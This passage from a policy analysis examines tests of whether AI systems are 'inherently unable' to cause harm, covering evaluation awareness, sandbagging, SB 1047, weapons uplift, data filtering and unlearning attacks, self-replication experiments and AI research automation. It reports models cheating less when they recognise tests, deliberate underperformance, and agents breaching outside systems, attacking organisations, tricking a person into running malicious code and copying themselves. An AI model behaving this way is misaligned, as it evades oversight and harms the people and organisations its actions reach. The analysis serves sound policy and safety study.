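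Other figures for evaluation awareness are lower, but they measure different things. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that an earlier model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a stricter measure, which counts a transcript only if readings of the model's internal state connect the awareness to a concrete choice. Cheema reports that 43% of transcripts met this standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behavior, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the results.

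Some early evidence suggests that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark. The rate for Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The experiment also measured models' tendency to cheat, which doesn't show whether they would conceal a capability, such as knowledge about pathogens, during a test.

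The main danger for a test of inability is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a January note by the law firm CMS, reports that AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but had no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It listed as limitations of that argument that these capabilities might be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes.

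As an extreme case of sandbagging, suppose a model recognised 96% of its tests and deliberately failed every test it recognised, which nobody has found Mythos 5.2 to do. Only 12 of 300 attempts would then be genuine, and the upper bound on the model's success rate would rise from 1% to 22%. If it recognised and deliberately failed all of its tests, the 300 failures would be no evidence of inability.

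Evaluators can respond by making tests more realistic, and AISI has built a tool that simulates the environments in which companies deploy their models. They can also train the model directly on the task, which makes it harder for the model to hide its ability. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built models that hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that training on a few good demonstrations of the task often restored the ability. But someone has to provide the demonstrations. Evaluators can easily write them for school mathematics, but demonstrations of how to make a new kind of weapon may not exist, and few people would want anyone to create them.

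### California drafts an inability test

SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, tried to turn inability into a legal standard. Under the April text, a developer had to decide before training a covered model whether it could make a positive safety determination. To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, even after allowing for a safety margin and later modifications.

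The bill defined a hazardous capability by the harm it would enable: mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; or the same amount of damage by a model acting autonomously in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. The harm had to be significantly harder to cause without such a model. The definition also included abilities that appeared only after outside experts modified the model to demonstrate them, so a developer could not pass by making little effort to find them.

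This wording improved on "inherently unable" by naming the harms, comparing the model with what people could already do without one, and requiring reasonable confidence instead of certainty. But its list of harms ended with unspecified "other threats" of comparable severity, which a developer cannot rule out by testing for known dangers such as help with a cyberattack.

The bill offered developers a shortcut that required no dangerous tests. A model qualified if it would score lower than a comparison model on all the relevant benchmarks and had no greater general capability. The comparison model could be either one that the bill did not cover and that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities, or one that already had a positive safety determination.

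This is sensible, because testing every weaker version of a model that experts had already examined thoroughly would be wasteful. But the comparison with uncovered models would rarely have helped. The April text covered any model that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so any uncovered model was weaker than that. A covered model could score lower than an uncovered one only if its developer had used an enormous amount of compute with poor results. The comparison with a cleared model was more useful, but one mistaken determination could have cleared every weaker model after it. General benchmarks may also miss a specialised danger. A model trained heavily on virology could score lower than a general chatbot and still be far more useful to someone making a pathogen.

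A developer that made the determination had to certify its reasons to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury. A developer that made an honest mistake still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements. These rules encouraged developers to admit mistakes and made it risky to lie. But the deadline was too short, because many of a model's abilities come to light only when large numbers of people use it. A developer that discovered its error in the second month after training had no protection under this rule.

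A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model if it first secured the model against theft, made sure it could shut the model down, and wrote a safety protocol. The protocol had to specify which tests and results would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability. It also had to explain how the tests accounted for the safety margin and for possible modification of the model by outside experts, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. The developer ran the tests after training and could then make the determination. This was the strongest part of the scheme because the developer had to commit to a standard before seeing the results.

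### Why the exemption disappeared

By 5 June the legislators had renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and softened it. Developers had been required to decide whether a model qualified, but the new text said only that they "may" do so. They also no longer had to exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability. They had only to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have one and would not come close, which the text said did not mean full or practical certainty. The shortcut still referred to benchmarks in the definition of a covered model, although the legislators had removed them from that definition.

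Two weeks later the Assembly committee proposed to delete the exemption. In its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the committee objected that developers had to assess a model before they had trained it, "that is, before it exists". It quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which called this a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer could not assess a model without training it.

Both the April and June texts of the bill avoided this catch-22 by letting a developer train a model under the protective measures and claim the exemption after testing the finished model. The legislators could have fixed the timing problem by deleting only the forecast and keeping the determination made after training.

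The committee's other, more fundamental reason was that the whole bill rested on the idea that advanced models are "inherently risky above a certain compute threshold", so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. This is hard to reconcile with another passage of the same analysis, where the committee accepts that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless". If some are harmless, an exemption is a natural way to release them from the bill's duties. The better argument for deleting the exemption is that developers certified themselves and a successful claim removed all later duties, so a mistaken exemption would have left the most dangerous models with the least supervision.

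Under the committee's amendments, all developers of covered models had to set up a governance programme and assess each model's risks after training. They could not use or release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, and from 2028 they would need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor. Developers therefore no longer gained anything by showing that a model was unable to do harm. They had to show that the remaining risk was reasonable, and both safeguards and missing abilities could count towards this.

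Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and computation needed to develop a model or on the system's actual risks. He warned that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by focusing on the largest and most expensive models. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

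The exemption would have addressed part of this criticism, since it was the only provision that excused a large model from the bill's duties because of what it could not do. It would not have addressed Newsom's concern about smaller, specialised models, most of which the bill had never covered.

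## Inability to assist with weapons of mass destruction

Under the third of the five tests, the agency would consider whether a system is inherently unable to assist with weapons of mass destruction, meaning nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. The result depends on how "assist" is defined, and Mowshowitz's paraphrase doesn't define it. Under the broadest definition, a school chemistry textbook would count as assistance. Most research on the question concerns biology, where the main obstacles are knowledge and laboratory skill. Building a nuclear weapon also requires materials that governments guard closely.

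### Four degrees of assistance

A model can help in at least four ways:

- It can repeat public facts that the user could find in a library or on the web.
- It can save an expert time on work that the expert could have done alone.
- It can enable a novice to make a known weapon that was previously out of reach.
- It can enable something new, a weapon that even experts could not otherwise have developed.

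Taken literally, the test counts all four. Any model trained on a biology textbook can repeat public facts, and translation software saves experts time. Nearly every language model would fail, along with search engines and much ordinary software, so the test would not help the agency identify which systems are dangerous.

The four kinds of help are not neatly ordered from mild to severe. Saving a state laboratory a year of work could do more harm than slightly improving a novice's chances. One model may also offer several kinds of help at once. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had probably crossed the company's threshold for known weapons, and that its "specific, actionable information" might save even experts time.

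### Comparing the model with what people already have

Legislators have tried to exclude textbooks by comparing a model's help with what people could do without it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Lori Trahan's office describes a July 2026 version of her FRONTIER Act, which she has since revised. That version defines a catastrophic risk partly as a model materially contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, by "providing assistance not otherwise publicly available" with a weapon. The definition excludes publicly accessible information. The April 2024 text of California's SB 1047 used a different test, which was whether the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model".

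Either wording allows a model to repeat textbook material, but the two differ on harder cases. Suppose a model processes a thousand published papers, identifies which ones contain mistakes, and explains to a beginner why an experiment failed. Every fact it used is public, but nobody had published that explanation. A developer could argue that Trahan's exclusion for public information covers it. California's wording leaves less room for this argument because the test is how hard it would be to cause the harm without the model, wherever the facts came from.

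The two also treat rival models differently. Under one, a developer could call help publicly available if anyone can already download a model that gives it, so developers could use each release to justify the next. California compared the user with someone who had no covered model at all, so a developer could not use a competitor's frontier model as an excuse. California's wording is therefore the better starting point for an agency.

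"Significantly" still needs a number. Researchers call the difference a model makes "uplift", and one way to express it is as a ratio:

uplift = chance of success with the model ÷ chance of success with the best alternatives

An agency could set a maximum ratio for a specified task and type of person. It would also have to consider the starting chance, because doubling a one-in-a-million chance adds far less danger than doubling a one-in-twenty chance.

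### Leaving the knowledge out

The most promising way to make a model unable to help with weapons of mass destruction is to keep the relevant knowledge out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on ordinary text and some on text without material about dangerous biology. The filter used key terms that another model had extracted from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology, and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. The strict version removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the main training text. A milder version, used in the last phase of training, sent flagged documents to a second program that kept the ones it classified as harmless. The second program used less than 1% of the compute that training required.

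O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with the biology part of WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics that are close to weapons work but harmless in themselves. Models can beat random guessing on it without knowing the subject, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for guessing. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also made a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

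O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas attackers can usually undo earlier protections within a few hundred steps. This is a large improvement, but the attack took only 17 hours on two chips and used about 0.06% as much text as the original training. For the protection to last up to the 25% retraining limit in SB 1047's June 2024 text, it would have to withstand about 450 times as much retraining as this attack used.

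They concede that anyone who can run a hundred training steps can cheaply run thousands more. They expect getting good data to be the real obstacle, because the WMDP materials cost more than $200,000 to make and truly dangerous ones would require rarer expertise. This argument is reasonable for a lone amateur but weaker for a government laboratory, which may already have the data.

The filter fails when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked them with and without a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Filtered models did well with the abstract. Circuit-breaking, further training that disrupts a model's processing of chosen topics, prevented this. But no defence they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstracts. They point out that a person who can search for the answer hardly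 needs a model to repeat it. This is true of simple facts, but a novice may need the model to interpret a difficult paper, and agents now routinely search the web.

These models were small and deliberately undertrained, which leaves open whether filtering works on larger ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They trained models across a hundredfold range of sizes and found that the filter was more effective on larger models. For the largest, it slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in compute.

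Partial filtering seems to achieve much less. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, a pair of models with public weights that it released in August 2025. In OpenAI's tests, the larger model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets, perhaps because half of a large scientific literature is still a lot to learn from.

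No data filter catches all dangerous text, and stricter filters remove more harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes training the model so that the unwanted knowledge collects in a particular group of parameters, which the developer then erases. In a test that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, this method preserved more of the model's other knowledge than filtering did when both removed the same amount of biology knowledge. It also worked better than filtering on dangerous text that nobody had labelled, but it needed more compute.

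### Teaching a model to forget

Filtering requires a new training run, so developers would much rather remove knowledge from a model they already have. Researchers call this unlearning, and most of it has proved easy to reverse. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey from July, describes an attack on a well-known method called RMU. Further training on as few as 10 examples, unrelated to the forgotten subject, restored most of the hazardous ability. Another attack altered the signals passing through the model as it ran, without changing the weights, and the model then scored 64.7% on the WMDP biology questions, compared with 64.4% before the unlearning.

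The survey concludes that existing methods mainly hide knowledge instead of removing it. According to the survey, this hiding is fragile partly because some methods make the model do badly on the forbidden questions only while its parameters stay within a narrow range, and even a little retraining moves them out of it.

Two other studies support this conclusion. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) retested several well-known methods, and none prevented relearning once the attacker had tried enough learning rates. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) introduces a new method, K-FADE, and reports that neither it nor the older methods withstood an attack of only 200 training steps. But a company that keeps control of the weights can reapply K-FADE with little compute each time a customer retrains the model through its service. Unlearning can therefore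 be a useful safeguard for a closed model, as long as the company maintains it.

Newer methods have held up better in their developers' own tests. With *RepSelect* (2026), an attacker who knew how the method worked recovered little of the removed knowledge over ten passes through the relearning data, although ordinary retraining recovered more. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) assumes an attacker who also has the original model and tries to copy its internal signals. This test is deliberately harsh, since such an attacker would have no need to attack the weaker copy, and it undid several times less of the new method's unlearning than of the next best method's. An agency should have independent teams attack much larger models before it accepts either method as proof of inability, because earlier methods also looked effective until other people tested them.

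### OpenAI tries to make its own model dangerous

A developer can test the most dangerous version of a model it can build, rather than testing how the model resists one kind of attack. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, before OpenAI released it. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and millions of dollars for computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

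The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it to research biology with a web browser. The training data included published laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors, because the model being trained lagged furthest behind human experts at finding such errors.

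The modified model improved on many biology tests but still did worse than experts at correcting protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, with browsing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached the "High" level for biology, at which a model gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats.

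This is much better evidence than a count of refusals, because it concerns the model that an attacker would use. But OpenAI also based its decision to release on the fact that another open model already scored about as well on most of the tests, reasoning that its own would add little. As with Trahan's wording, developers could then use each open model to justify releasing the next. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that gpt-oss might still add a small amount of new biological capability, which would be enough to fail the model bill's test if read literally. Their result also depends on the training data and methods of 2025, and anyone can repeat the exercise on the same weights with better data and methods.

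### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model's high scores on written tests do not show that a person could do the laboratory work with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that represent the steps of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was one that researchers commonly use to deliver genes.

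Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference in the main result was not statistically significant, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

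Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all five tasks to get a better estimate. For the three central tasks, they put the uplift ratio at 1.32, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 of 1,000 similar novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 87 would succeed with models, with a 95% range from 46 to 155.

Some results suggested that the models helped. In growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models finished about six days sooner. That group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. But the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models lost confidence in them, while people without models became more convinced that one would have helped.

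The trial is weak evidence about models released since then. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology systems make fewer of the errors with sequences and protocols that held participants back. Users may also have become better at getting help from models. In the trial, 40% of the group with models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial still gives a lasting reason not to infer laboratory success from test scores, because laboratory work requires manual skill and the ability to recognize healthy cells by sight, which a chatbot cannot give its user.

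The trial also does not show that the models of 2025 were unable to help, because it was too small. In May of that year, Anthropic had activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain such weapons. Participants in the trial used models from the same series.

An agency would also want to know at which stages of a project a model helps. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study designed partly to find this out. The study tests novices on tasks done on a computer to identify the phases of decision-making in which models help most, the point at which more help adds nothing, and the cases where a model makes people do worse. Such studies need no laboratory, so researchers could repeat them for each new model, but they leave out the manual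 work that most of Hong's participants failed at.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds that correspond to the last two kinds of assistance. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical skills make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 covers replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 but below CB-2. Later that month, it reached the same judgement on Claude Opus 5.5, which shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

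CB-2 originally focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The new wording requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. The new wording is more specific, but it also raises the threshold, because a model could help a team without being able to replace its best member. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 in June, it thought the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards, but still placed it below CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The same evidence might have put Mythos 5 above the threshold under the old wording.

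In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to complete a scientific task with the model, on either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth metals. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken 15 working days (120 hours, at eight hours a day), compared with an estimate of 8.4 days for Opus 5.5.

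The quality of the ideas was much lower. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its suggestions were. The exercise suggests that Mythos 5.2 can save skilled people a lot of time but cannot replace the best of them. Graders and participants estimated the time savings rather than measuring them.

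Mowshowitz agreed that the model had probably not crossed the threshold, but asked what score would have shown that it had. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The first problem is more serious for a regulator, because a company that sets no score in advance can always decide that the latest improvement fell just short of the threshold.

If the model bill's third test covers help for novices with known weapons, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 fail it by Anthropic's own judgement. They could pass only if "assist" meant enabling something new. Even then, Anthropic's stated uncertainty about Mythos 5.1 would make it hard to show that this model passes.

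### What medicine would lose

The knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon also helps people develop vaccines, track outbreaks and treat poisoning, so safeguards that block it hinder this work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because too many of them stopped harmless requests. The model still refused dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, which continued to hinder researchers in those fields.

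A company can quickly loosen a filter on its service, but it can't easily restore knowledge that it left out of training. Filters on training data also make mistakes. In the last phase of training, the strict filter that O'Brien and colleagues used removed 9.4% of documents and the milder one removed 5%, so the second program had classified almost half of the flagged documents as harmless. Rathi and Radford found that removing individual tokens instead of whole documents does less damage to other abilities for the same reduction in the unwanted one. But their demonstration also shows that a filter can thoroughly remove a model's knowledge of medicine, which most users would want it to have.

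Companies can reduce this drawback by giving more access to people they trust, as Anthropic does for biomedical researchers through its Life Sciences Verification Program. O'Brien and colleagues instead suggest keeping the dangerous material out of the model's training data and letting trusted users connect the model to a restricted database. Someone who stole the weights would then get a model without that knowledge. The proposal depends on the weakness they found in filtering, which is that a filtered model can still make good use of dangerous information supplied to it.

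Both arrangements depend on knowing whom to trust, and scientific credentials may not be enough. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". An agency that allowed this kind of access would have to inspect how a company checks and monitors its customers, because the system would be able to assist those customers with weapons of mass destruction.

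## Inability to replicate autonomously or to accelerate research

The fourth of the five tests is whether a system is inherently unable to replicate autonomously, and the fifth is whether it is inherently unable to accelerate science or engineering enough to threaten national security. A developer can leave virology out of a model's training data and still sell the model to most customers, but these two abilities are much harder to leave out because they consist largely of ordinary skill with software and experiments.

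### The parts of replication

To replicate, a model first needs its own weights, or a leaked or published copy of them. It also needs a computer powerful enough to run them, which it can pay for or take over. It then has to install the weights, along with the software that lets it use tools, and start the copy. Finally, the copy has to persist, which may mean paying bills, moving to another machine or making further copies before anyone shuts it down.

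*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023), published by METR, gave an early definition of autonomous replication. Under this definition, a system is capable if it can make money, use the money to get computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change its approach when a strategy fails. The definition excludes stealing the weights so that the threshold would still be useful after a leak. An agency that requires systems to be "inherently" unable to replicate should also exclude weight theft, because a model in a well-guarded data centre may be unable to copy itself only because of the security there.

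A little arithmetic shows why persistence matters so much. If each copy makes *n* attempts to replicate before someone shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it produces on average

*R* = *n* × *p*

new copies. The population tends to grow if *R* is above 1 and to die out if it is below. A model that succeeds 10% of the time can spread if each copy gets 11 attempts, while one that succeeds 80% of the time will die out if each copy gets only one. Nearly all the published measurements concern *p*. The value of *n* depends mostly on how quickly defenders react.

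### From twelve tasks to working copies

Kinniment and colleagues at METR built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks, ranging from finding a file to phishing a volunteer. They chose tasks they thought were easier than replicating in the real world, so an agent that failed most of them was presumably unable to replicate. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing task, one agent researched a different person with the same name. The researchers concluded that these agents were "far from capable" of autonomous replication, but warned that other people could build better agents from the same models and that the tests gave little assurance about the next generation.

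In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute introduced RepliBench, which has 20 families of tasks covering obtaining resources, acquiring model weights, starting copies and persisting. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. This doesn't show that the model was close to full replication, because a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked. If the attempts are independent, a 6.7% chance of success on each is enough to reach 50%. The institute also tested the skills separately, and an agent with an even chance at each of four stages would complete all four in a row only about 6% of the time.

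A group at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that systems built on two open models, from Meta and Alibaba, could copy themselves. It warned that AI systems might one day "form an AI species". The group's *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) found that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves, and that this ability increased with general intelligence.

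Air and colleagues object that the agents in the Fudan experiments already had access to the machine they copied themselves to. The objection is fair, because installing a published model on a computer one already controls is routine system administration. The experiments did not test whether the agents could earn money, find a computer or survive any resistance, so the term "red line" was too strong. They did show that starting a copy was no longer much of an obstacle for an open model.

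Air and colleagues at Palisade Research told AI agents to break into a computer and copy a model onto it without further human help. They counted a run as successful if the copy answered questions. The open Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

| Model | Released | Runs without a refusal | Runs that produced a working copy |
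|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | – | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | – | 48 | 33% |

The GPT results show how quickly a finding of inability can go out of date. By the earlier formula for repeated failures, GPT-5.1's 85 failures put its success rate below about 3.5% with 95% confidence. An agency could reasonably have called that good evidence of inability, at least for this set-up. GPT-5.4 came out four months later and succeeded in a third of its runs.

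The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and its success rate falls to 15% if these count as failures. Excluding refusals is right for a claim of inherent inability.

Some copies made further copies. With the larger Qwen model, 9% of attempts succeeded at the second step and 6% at the third, so a three-step chain with one attempt per step would succeed about once in a thousand tries. But one chain of the smaller model started on a machine in Canada and reached computers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

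The target computers were deliberately easy to attack. Each had a single weakness, no defences, and chips suitable for running the model. No agent had to earn money, and nobody tried to shut the copies down. The experiment shows that these models could break into a computer and copy themselves onto it under favourable conditions, but not that any of them could survive for a month on the internet. The favourable conditions matter less for the fourth test as written, because a system that succeeds 81% of the time against a weak target is hardly "inherently unable" to replicate. Opus 4.6 is also now several models behind the best that Anthropic sells.

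A system may be able to copy itself but never do so. Air and colleagues distinguish capability from propensity, which is how inclined a model is to copy itself. They cite a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they controlled a group of computers and their work was under pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds a test in which an automatic process repeatedly shuts down the services an agent is running. Such results would matter a great deal to an agency deciding how worried to be, but they don't affect whether a system passes the fourth test, which concerns only what it can do.

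### Agents that left their test environments

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its models had breached Hugging Face, the attack mentioned earlier. Anthropic also disclosed that summer that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three real organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents from both companies had taken unauthorised actions in its own tests, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*).

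These incidents bear on the main weakness of the Palisade experiment, because Hugging Face had not set up its systems to be easy to enter. They also show agents gaining access to outside computers without a person directing them to, which is one of the harder parts of replication, though replication requires more than breaking in.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that on 20 July the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy.

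In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission had sent both companies requests for information. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisations based in the European Union. On 6 December it was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January, and that a fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

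The AI Act exempts research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, which happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The model bill would have had a similar gap if the agency had applied the fourth test only at deployment. A system that can copy itself can do so during testing, so an agency would need to check for this ability before anyone applies to release the system.

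### Why the ability comes with ordinary skill

Nobody has to teach a model to replicate. Each part of the job closely resembles work that customers pay for:

| Part of replication | Ordinary work that uses the same skills |
|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Moving and backing up very large files |
| Obtaining money and computing | Freelance programming; ordering and setting up rented servers |
| Starting a copy | Installing an AI model for a customer |
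| Persisting | Keeping a website running and restarting it after a failure |

Two of METR's 12 tasks were to install an open model on a rented server and to write a script that restarts a program whenever the machine restarts. A junior engineer might finish either in a few hours. In a more demanding scenario from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an agent has to keep a service running as demand changes. This can require more copies of the model, so replication is part of the assigned task.

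Replication and programming also both require an agent to work for a long time without losing track of its task. An agent that gives up after its first error cannot replicate and is of little use for a day's programming. This explains why success rates at replication rose so steeply between releases of Claude and GPT without anyone having to train the models for it. The Fudan group's finding that the ability to replicate increases with general intelligence is consistent with this explanation.

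Data filtering, which worked fairly well for biology, would therefore make the model much less useful here. To make a model inherently unable to replicate, the developer would have to remove much of its knowledge of operating systems, servers and software installation, and perhaps also its ability to persist on long tasks. The resulting model might still be a good translator or tutor, but it could not work as a software agent.

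Only some of the skills are dangerous, so a developer could remove a model's knowledge of how to break into computers and leave the rest. That would help, but an agent with money can rent a computer legally, and programmers also need to find flaws in software to repair them. Size is another obstacle to replication. A model that needs a rack of specialised chips can run in far fewer places than Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one chip. Size is a property of the system itself, so this obstacle remains if the weights leak, though it weakens as people find ways to compress models.

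Developers have stopped using replication to decide what they may release. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's first safety policy made it a trigger for stricter safeguards, a 2024 version reduced it to a "checkpoint", and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays releases. An agency could conclude that the threshold was badly chosen or that the companies abandoned it just as their models were about to reach it, and the published success rates are consistent with both explanations.

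### How much AI research AI already does

As Mowshowitz paraphrases it, the fifth test concerns acceleration of "scientific or engineering progress" in general. The best measurements cover only AI research, because the companies doing it can observe their own staff.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities and judged the results. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

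OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates that agents completed without help 46% of the tasks given to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Results varied a lot by type of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, as Udinmwen (2026) also reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, about four times the August figure.

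It would be wrong to conclude that research is now 46% automated, or nearly twice as fast. The figure covers tasks of one length that researchers chose to hand over. Even a true share of all work would translate into speed in a less obvious way. If AI takes over a share *s* of the work and does it *k* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If AI did 46% of the work instantly, research would go 1.85 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to do at least 90% of the work. OpenAI similarly warns that the least automatable tasks will become the bottlenecks, and adds that computing power is another. This calculation can understate the speedup because it is based on people doing the same work as before. Researchers with cheap agents may run experiments that nobody would otherwise have run.

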